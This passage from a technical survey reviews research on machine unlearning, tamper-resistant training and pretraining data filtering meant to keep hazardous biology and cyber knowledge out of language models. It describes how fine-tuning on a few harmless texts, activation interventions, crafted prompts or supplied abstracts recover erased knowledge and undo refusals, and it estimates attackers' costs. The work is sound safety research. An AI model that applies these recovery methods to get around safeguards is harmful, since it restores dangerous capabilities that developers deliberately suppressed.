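Those models are long obsolete, but the next generation did no better. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Jailbreaks, which the model had resisted before, then succeeded 72.5% of the time on average.

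Research on the internals of models suggests an explanation. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that the places where a model stores facts stay much the same between pretraining and the finished assistant, while the internal directions associated with refusal change substantially. Refusal training thus seems to add a behaviour while barely changing the model's underlying knowledge.

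### RMU, a method for erasing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself from a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the most studied methods, along with a test of hazardous knowledge on which the method lowers a model's score. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

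The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but safe enough to publish. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is less informative because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

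Their method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model computes in layers, each of which turns one list of activations into the next. RMU picks a fairly early layer and fine-tunes the model so that this layer's activations go wrong on hazardous text but stay the same on ordinary text. The forget loss *F* measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a chosen target:

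*F = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text.*

*h(t)* is the list of activations that the model being trained produces at the chosen layer for token *t*. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, a list of random numbers scaled to length 1. The number *c* sets how far along that direction the target lies, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences.

The retain loss *R* measures how much the activations on ordinary text have changed:

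*R = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text,*

where *h₀(t)* comes from a frozen copy of the original model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

*L = F + αR,*

and *α* sets how much the ordinary text counts.

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, the direction *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) contributes 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss, and training pushes it towards the target. If this push also moves an ordinary token from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), the retain loss is only 0.25, but with *α* = 1,200, the value for Zephyr-7B, it adds 300 to the total. Training therefore favours changes that hardly affect ordinary text.

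Li and colleagues used biology papers and GitHub passages about hacking as hazardous text, and Wikipedia as ordinary text. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
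| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, while average scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by at most two points. But within MMLU, Yi-34B dropped from 57.2% to 22.3% on ordinary virology and from 84% to 46% on ordinary computer security. If a developer erased a model's knowledge of exploits this way, people defending their networks would also lose much of its help.

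At first, the erasure looked deep. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, recovered answers from the unlearned models with accuracy only slightly above chance. An automated jailbreak got the original Yi-34B to answer a hazardous question in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The jailbreak test used only one question from each subject.

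The way RMU works gives some reason to doubt that it removes knowledge. It changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues say that it may obscure knowledge more than erase it. An earlier version pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but they found that the push worked because it made the activations larger, whatever its direction. Later layers then had trouble processing them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides further evidence that the exact target matters little. Replacing RMU's random direction with one associated with truthfulness still produced unlearning, and also raised the model's score on a test of truthful answers. A method that disrupts activations partway through the model could leave much of the knowledge in later layers intact.

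Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an unlearned model on the hacking texts, and its cybersecurity score recovered. But they had used the same texts for unlearning, so fine-tuning may have uncovered hidden knowledge or taught the knowledge again.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They start with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If an unlearning method has truly removed this fact, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been had the answer been 1949. In symbols,

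*I(U(θ); Y) = 0,*

where *θ* is the original weights, *U(θ)* the weights after unlearning and *Y* the correct answer. The mutual information *I* measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. A developer applies unlearning to all of them. A tester then retrains the model on four fifths of the facts, 628 in each experiment, and asks about the remaining 157. Retraining on the 628 can't teach the model the other 157, so if it answers those correctly, it still had them after unlearning.

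The main tests used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, a method that trains the model to make the forbidden text less probable, and one that trains it on wrong answers. The facts came from historical dates, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger considered only cases in which unlearning had cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then calculated

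*recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.*

For knowledge from the first stage of training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%, but a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and so have a "recovery rate" of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a recovered share of (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25), or about 81%, which still means that most of the knowledge survived.

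This shows that unlearning hid the facts rather than removing them, because the retraining data did not include the facts the model recovered. Unlearning seems to have given the model a general tendency to do badly on this kind of question, and retraining on some of the facts removed that tendency for all of them. This conclusion depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger tested invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people reached at most 31.2% after the retraining, not far above chance.

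They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, which left the weights trained on them intact. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

Stronger erasure didn't prevent recovery, even when it damaged the model's other abilities. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on ordinary material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered a large part of the erased dates.

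Unlearning partly succeeded only when the models had learned the invented birthdays by fine-tuning. In that case, two of the three methods (all but RMU) kept the recovery rate below 35%, which is close to chance. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be more superficial and so easier to erase. This is little help with exploits or virology, which models learn mostly in the first stage of training. It also means experiments on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

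If retraining a model on some of the supposedly erased facts doesn't bring back the others, that doesn't prove they were removed, because the model might hide each fact separately. The test also doesn't work for skills, because a tester can't divide the ability to program into independent parts and retrain on some of them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about writing exploits than about knowing dates.

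### Ten unrelated examples

If unlearning mainly hides knowledge, it may be no better than refusal training. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used three versions of the model: the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released, one they trained away from the hazardous answers using negative preference optimisation (NPO), and one they trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. They then fine-tuned each version on ten general biology texts chosen to exclude the hazardous topics. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

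| Protection | Score before fine-tuning | Score after ten examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

By this measure, RMU was less durable than refusal training. NPO was the most durable, but it had also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points, compared with one for RMU. With a thousand examples, all three models recovered fully. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on public medical articles was enough to restore harmful knowledge.

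Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without changing any weights. They raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, about what it was before unlearning, by intervening in its activations as it ran, and to 53.9% by using specially constructed prompts. RMU therefore doesn't support the claim that the model cannot produce the knowledge without further training, which is a weaker claim than resistance to fine-tuning.

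In RMU's favour, Łucki and colleagues needed the model's weights, which a customer of a closed service doesn't have, to construct their prompts. With these prompts, the model's answers in conversation were often wrong and overconfident, so a recovered exam score doesn't guarantee useful help. They also found that hazardous answers were harder to read from the activations of the RMU model than from those of the refusal-trained one. Unlearning changes more inside the model than refusal training does, but this gave little protection against someone who could train the model.

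### Training a model to resist training

A developer could accept that some knowledge remains and try to make it expensive to recover. Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method for this called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer repeatedly plays the attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, sees how much the copy has learned, and changes the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The goal is to find weights *θ* that minimise

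*λ₁ · (average of D(attack(θ)) over many attacks) + λ₂ · R(θ).*

Here *attack(θ)* is the model after an attacker has fine-tuned it, and *D* is low if this model is still very uncertain about hazardous text. *R* again penalises changes on ordinary text, and the two *λ*'s set the balance between *D* and *R*.

The choice of *D* mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's error. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered and continued. When the researchers rewarded uncertainty instead, the model eventually blocked the practice attacks from beginning to end.

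They then tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. In biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. RMU lowered this to 31.2%, but the attacks brought the average back up to 64.9%. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after them. In cybersecurity, the score with TAR rose only from 23.6% to 28.6%. However, TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects, and it helped much less with refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

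An average over attacks is a poor guide to safety, because an attacker needs only the one that works best. If 23 attacks left the score at 30% and three restored it to 70%, the average would be 34.6%, close to the result for biology. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the attacks used in training. They expect developers to be able to patch such weaknesses, but a patch would not protect weights that an attacker already has.

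In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful text into noise. They found that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure, even to its random elements, could determine whether a defence appeared to hold. They advise developers to limit their claims to narrow, well-tested kinds of attack. Deeb and Roger similarly found that, after a wider search for fine-tuning settings, a model protected with RepNoise did as well as an unprotected one given the same training.

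Tamper resistance also complicates the test that judges removal by how much effort it takes to restore a skill. If fine-tuning doesn't restore the skill easily, the skill looks absent, although the knowledge may still be in the model and just be harder to recover. This need not matter for safety. As Deeb and Roger admit, removal is a stronger condition than safety strictly requires, and a protection that nobody has the resources to break would be enough. But the developer has measured the effort needed for the attacks it tried, while the safety argument depends on the easiest attack that exists.

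### Starting from fresh weights

If a model's weights retain traces of an unlearned capability, one remedy is to discard the weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes to unlearn first and then train a new model, with random initial weights, on the unlearned model's answers. This is distillation, which competitors can also use to copy a model's abilities. Even if unlearning only suppressed the hazardous knowledge in the first model, that model's answers no longer show it, so the new model has nothing to learn it from.

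Training a whole new model takes a lot of compute, so the paper also tests a less demanding method that partly scrambles the old weights with random noise and then distils the unlearned model into them. More noise makes the erasure more robust but takes more training to repair. In small experiments with language and arithmetic, the method at its strongest setting matched a model that had never seen the unwanted material, using 60–80% of the compute needed to train from scratch. This is far better than RMU's result and fits the idea that the old weights were the problem. The method was also more robust than ordinary unlearning on WMDP. Even so, 60–80% of the compute needed to train a frontier model is an enormous amount to use for removing one subject.

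A developer could save most of that cost by changing only the weights that store the unwanted knowledge, if it knew which ones they were. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current methods find those weights. Normally nobody knows where a model stores a fact, so the researchers chose the locations in advance. They trained models with one billion and seven billion weights on personal details of invented people, split into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept. Each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

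Boglioni and colleagues checked whether unlearning had changed the right weights. Their measure is the probability that a weight from the forget groups shows more sign of unlearning than a weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance level. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three current methods scored 0.515, even though it almost completely stopped the model from giving out the addresses. A simple method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915.

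Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten addresses would reappear. The method that used information about where the facts were stored leaked the fewest addresses, but for phone and driver's licence numbers, the best method without that information resisted recovery equally well. The experiment also made removal easier than it is in practice by confining each fact to known weights, whereas an ordinary model may spread its knowledge widely. They suggest that developers could confine sensitive material to chosen weights during training, which would require planning for its removal before training begins.

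Atil and colleagues report that RMU sometimes fails to lower a model's score on hazardous knowledge at all. They tested it on four open-weight models with seven to eight billion parameters. They gave each model a combined score by multiplying the hazardous knowledge it lacked by the general knowledge it kept, with both corrected for guessing. RMU raised the combined score from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B but changed it by 0.01 or less for the other three models. Their own variant did better on three of the models but scored zero on Llama 3.1 8B.

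Poor settings may explain part of this. Tamirisa and colleagues lowered the biology score of the closely related Llama 3 8B with RMU, and Atil and colleagues found that the best value of *α* varies widely between models. RMU also worked on Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made. A developer can't assume that published settings will work on its own model. All these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about how unlearning would work on a model like Mythos 5.

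### Who gets to do the fine-tuning

So far the attacker has had the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the new version on its own servers. The broadband company might upload ten thousand old support conversations so that its assistant learns the names of its routers.

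The developer can screen these examples before training, but a filter that looks for dangerous content won't catch harmless data that weakens safeguards. Harmless data weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten texts on general biology undid RMU, and public medical articles had a similar effect. The broadband company's conversations might weaken its assistant's refusals without anyone intending it. The developer therefore also has to test the model after training and keep its classifiers running in front of it.

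Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed services and suggest applying it after the customer's fine-tuning, just before deployment. The customer then never trains the unlearned model, so the relearning results don't directly apply. Prompts could still recover the capability, but a customer would have to find them without the weights and under the developer's monitoring. Unlearning can also damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A hospital that had paid to fine-tune a model on virology might get back one that had lost that knowledge. For such customers, Li and colleagues propose access to the full model after checks on their identity and intended use. Anthropic later took a similar approach with Mythos 5.

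None of this is possible once somebody else has the weights. The attacker chooses the data and the method, can try as often as the hardware allows, and can start again from a clean copy after each failure. The earlier risk calculation used an invented 40% probability that someone would restore a removed skill after publication. For a model protected only by RMU, that looks much too low. If ten harmless texts are enough to restore the skill, anyone who seriously tries will probably succeed, and publishing the model is nearly as risky as publishing it with nothing removed.

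On a closed service, the same unlearning can still be useful as a control measure because it adds another obstacle behind the classifiers. A developer who wants to use it in an inability argument would need to report what fine-tuning its testers tried and on what data. It would also help if, as Deeb and Roger ask, anyone who publishes an unlearning method said whether it is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access.

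## Keeping a capability out during training

Unlearning starts with a finished model, in which the unwanted knowledge is already mixed with everything else. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by acting during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Between August 2025 and November 2026, researchers tested four ways to do this. They filtered out whole documents, filtered out single tokens, confined the knowledge to weights that they later deleted, and trained a model against the knowledge while it learned everything else.

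Each team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject, as anyone with a copy of the weights could. The amount of training it takes to bring an ability back is called its restoration cost.

### Leaving out documents

The text used to train a modern model runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter must use little computing power per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched all the training text for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as likely to contain the unwanted material. The classifier used less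 than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For most of the training, they filtered more strictly than the design required, dropping every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of a short final stage.

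They tested the models with the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. They had found that a model could score 46% on these questions just by choosing the longest answer, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that version. Their general knowledge outside biology showed no decline.

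The attack consisted of 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored nothing in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. This contrast is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out.

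O'Brien and colleagues also tried going beyond filtering. They had another model write false versions of the biology documents and added these to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This brought no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

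### Leaving out single tokens

A document filter has to keep or reject a whole page, even if it is a page about gardening with one sentence about an infection. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how often documents mix medical and other text while trying to keep medicine out of a model and leave biology in. About 23% of the documents in their web text contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier labelled as medical, about half of the tokens were about something else. A document filter would let some medical text through and throw away a lot of harmless text.

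Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to judge each token in its context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then tried two ways of dealing with the tokens it flagged. The first, loss masking, leaves the text as it is but doesn't train the model to predict the flagged tokens. Training reduces

*L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁),*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to token *yₜ* after reading the earlier ones, and *mₜ* is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "She took warfarin for the clot and drove home", the model would get no practice at predicting "warfarin" or "clot", but it would still read both words before predicting "drove home". It could learn something about medicine that way. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each flagged token with a blank.

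They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. To express how little medicine a filtered model knew, they worked out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. If the filtered model took *C* units to train and the unfiltered one would need only *C₀*, the slowdown is

*S = C / C₀.*

At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal produced one of more than 7,000-fold. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They became slightly worse at biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering worked better in larger models, but it had to start early. When Rathi and Radford began 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective.

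Refusal training can be combined with token removal. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think recognising medical questions is easy for this model, even without medical knowledge, because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

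The 7,000-fold slowdown measures a model's lack of knowledge before any attack. It does not indicate how much effort restoring the capability would take, because an attacker starts with a model that can already process English and has a good deal of biological knowledge.

### Giving the knowledge its own weights

Every filter lets some unwanted text through, and the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method meant to limit the harm from these mistakes. It keeps the unwanted text in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a small set of weights.

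Before training, the developer reserves a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the text into three piles: clearly unwanted, clearly harmless, and uncertain. In ordinary training, each weight *w* changes by a small step,

*w ← w − η·g,*

where *g*, the gradient, gives the direction that would increase the error and *η* sets the size of the step. When the text is clearly unwanted, the method sets *g* to zero for all the ordinary weights, so only the reserved ones learn from it. When the text is clearly harmless, the method switches the reserved weights off, which forces the rest of the model to manage without them. Uncertain text trains everything. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

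Reserving weights for an unwanted subject and deleting them after training handles text that has not been clearly classified better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, they respond most strongly to further text on their subject, even if it is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in small models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After deletion, the model's remaining ability in Spanish matched what an ordinary model would gain from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. With a filter, all 144 million would have contributed to that ability. The amount of Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

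Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared their method with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations, and with two document filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

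| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak document filter | 85 million |
| Strict document filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, or about 137 million tokens. Undoing the strict filter therefore took about two thirds as much biology as the filter had kept out, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. Selective Gradient Masking resisted relearning as well as the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. Part of its resistance may have come from the model being slightly worse at everything, since late in the attack it relearned biology at much the same rate as a weakly filtered model with less training.

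Confining knowledge this way, as Boglioni and colleagues suggested for sensitive material, can't help with a model that already exists. But it produces two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, share their weights. If a developer deleted the reserved weights before releasing the public version, anyone who stole that version would not get the knowledge. The developer would still have to guard the full version, but could keep it on fewer machines.

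### Training against the knowledge

The text that a filter rejects can also be put to use. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered web text and, after every 50 ordinary steps, took one step in the wrong direction on medical documents that the filter had removed:

*θ ← θ + c·η·∇L(θ).*

Here *θ* is all the weights, *L* is the model's error on the medical text, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *c* scales the step. Because this step has a plus sign where an ordinary step has a minus sign, it makes the text less probable instead of more probable. Such steps tend to damage a finished model's general abilities, but during pretraining the 50 ordinary steps between them repair most of the damage. The method takes about 2% more computing power.

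Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. Their filter removed the most medical fifth of the text, and the suppression steps used the most medical part of what was removed. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, this took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million after suppression. Restoring the capability after suppression therefore took about 20 times as many tokens as after document filtering alone, up from three times at the smallest size. Suppression barely worsened predictions of general text. It also worsened performance on biology questions, though less than token filtering did at the largest size.

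Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these are tiny amounts of training in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of what the developer used for pretraining. Each result comes from a single pretraining run, and the largest model used a gentler setting than the others, so the trend with model size is less certain than the headline figure.

It is also unclear whether suppression removes any knowledge that the filter had not already kept out. The model may contain less medical knowledge, or its knowledge may be arranged in a way that makes medicine slow to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question to later work. If the second explanation is right, suppression should be classed with tamper-resistant training, and a better attack might recover the capability with less training than the measured amount.

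### A worked comparison of restoration costs

Rathi and Radford compared their methods with RMU at 1.8 billion weights. RMU took 1.5 times fewer tokens to reverse than document filtering, 3 times fewer than loss masking and 13 times fewer than token removal. To an attacker, what matters is the bill. If an attack needs *n* tokens, a rough formula is

*cost = setup + n × (computing per token + text per token).*

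Using invented figures, suppose that reversing RMU takes one million tokens of suitable text, that setting up the attack costs $500 in labor, and that compute costs $1 per million tokens. The table shows the total cost when the text is free and when it costs $1,000 per million tokens.

| Protection | Tokens, relative to RMU | Cost with free text | Cost with expensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | $501 | $1,501 |
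| Document filtering | 1.5 | $502 | $2,002 |
| Loss masking | 3 | $503 | $3,503 |
| Token removal | 13 | $513 | $13,513 |

Token removal raises the attacker's costs by about 2% when the text is free, but ninefold when the text is expensive. The ratio of tokens is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much protection a method gives.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly note of their own result that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and that the extra steps cost very little. They expect good text to be the bottleneck. Creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000, and they estimate that a set of high-quality documents for an attack might cost tens of thousands. A shortage of good text is a plausible obstacle for weapons, where much of the useful material is secret or scattered, but much less so for programming.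 An attacker can also train on the same text several times, so the attack needs less new text than the total number of training tokens suggests.

Multiplying ratios from different studies does not reliably show how much harder DETER is to reverse than RMU. Glarou and Jaggi compared the two directly and found that DETER took 14 times as many tokens to reverse. In the separate studies, DETER took about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering, which took 1.5 times as many as RMU, so multiplying gives about 30. Using token filtering as the link instead gives nearly 120, because DETER took about 9 times as many tokens as token filtering, which took 13 times as many as RMU.

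The results differ because the studies use the same names for different things. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered, so their version was harder to reverse than filtering alone, while Rathi and Radford found that filtering was harder to reverse than RMU. The studies also differ on how much token filtering improves on document filtering, with one finding an improvement of about twofold and the other almost ninefold.

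The absolute figures are even further apart. Reversing a document filter took 85 million tokens in the weakly filtered Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues, but only 0.10 million in a model four times as large in the DETER study. The different performance targets probably explain much of this. The Wikipedia attack had to match a model trained on a great deal of Wikipedia biology, while the DETER attack trained on medical papers and had to match a model trained on general web pages. Learning the vocabulary and layout of medical papers may have closed much of the gap before the model had learned much medicine. At the end of the longest attacks, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. A ratio is therefore useful for ranking methods within one experiment, but a safety case needs to establish how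 much training it takes to restore the dangerous ability itself.

### What small models and medical text leave open

The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once the unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. Frontier models are far larger and learn more from each example. Filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

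Three of the four experiments also used a harmless subject, partly because small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure. Medicine and biology are poor substitutes for hazardous subjects in some respects. Both make up a noticeable share of ordinary text, and an attacker can download as much of either as they like. Hazardous material is rarer, so a capability that depends on it should be harder to restore. It is also harder to label, since the dangerous and useful versions of a laboratory method may differ by a sentence.

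Labelling errors also remove useful knowledge from the training data. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of hazardous biology text, only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. Much of the harmless text discarded with it was presumably biology that a student or doctor would want the model to know. This loss may not show up in the model's scores on general exams.

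Researchers have begun to study data filtering in specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes training several sizes of ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, on data with different amounts of filtering. It also points out a gap in the earlier evidence from Evo 2, a model of DNA. Evo 2's developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers later improved some of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back.

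A frontier developer would face the same problem, because measuring full restoration requires an unfiltered twin and few companies would train a second frontier model just for comparison. With Selective Gradient Masking, the model before deletion can serve as the twin. Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Without those details, an outsider can't estimate how much effort it would take to restore the capability.

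### Handing the knowledge back

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology that a non-expert could answer easily with the right abstract but would struggle to answer without it. The filtered models, which had resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The claim that a model cannot do something without further training is therefore false for these models.

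Circuit breaking helped with this because it disrupts the model's use of hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Circuit breaking and filtering together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination of defences resisted the attack when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can supply the answer, a person could have read it without the model. This is convincing for a single fact but less so when a strong model is given a long technical manual, because the model might explain the manual to somebody who couldn't follow it, adapt it to their equipment and correct their mistakes. The exam questions didn't test whether the model could do any of these things.

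On a closed service, reliance on the prompt can even be useful. The developer could connect a database of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers, so an access rule would again determine who gets the capability. Rathi and Radford add that a model without ready knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives a classifier more text in which to detect misuse.

### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

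Suppose a fact appears in 40 training documents and a filter catches 98% of such documents. On average, fewer than one gets through. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The filter may fail, but a slightly better one would probably succeed, and the model loses little besides that fact.

Now suppose that ten million documents help a model learn to program. The same filter would leave 200,000 of them, which is plenty to learn from. Removing those too would ruin the model for most of its customers. Writing exploits draws on all this material, including pages that never mention an attack. Leaving out descriptions of particular flaws and known attack tools would make the model slower or less reliable at some tasks, but it could still read a program closely and notice where it goes wrong.

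Rathi and Radford see the same weakness in their own method. Their classifier identifies tokens that are about medicine, but the developer wants to remove the tokens that make the model better at it. These are mostly the same tokens for facts, but they may not be for a skill. A passage about logic or statistics, for example, could improve the skill a good deal without the classifier flagging it.

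General ability can extend to specialised tasks, as a 2026 result shows. Anthropic tested its models on one step in designing adeno-associated viruses, simple viruses that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They could not have memorised the answers, because the candidates were unpublished ones developed by Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, but its Mythos-class models, using only biological reasoning, did better than sophisticated protein language models, which are built specifically for work with proteins.

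Leaving out text about this one task might therefore not keep the skill out, because a model could still reach it through general biology. The result doesn't prove this, because Mythos-class models were presumably trained on a lot of text about viruses and proteins, possibly including published experiments on similar shells. A version trained on none of that text might do badly, but nobody has published such a test. Anthropic also notes that shell assembly is the easiest trait of this kind to predict, so success here doesn't mean that the models can design a dangerous virus. But it does rule out the argument that a model can't do a task because nobody trained it to. Preventing this skill by filtering would probably require removing so much biology that the model would be of little use to gene therapy researchers.

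Tendencies are harder still to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that insulting somebody or agreeing to a bad request takes no precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove. Filtering works best against information that is exact, rare and hard to infer from other text. Some steps in making a weapon may fit that description, but most of what makes a model good at cyberattacks does not.

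### What "removed" can mean

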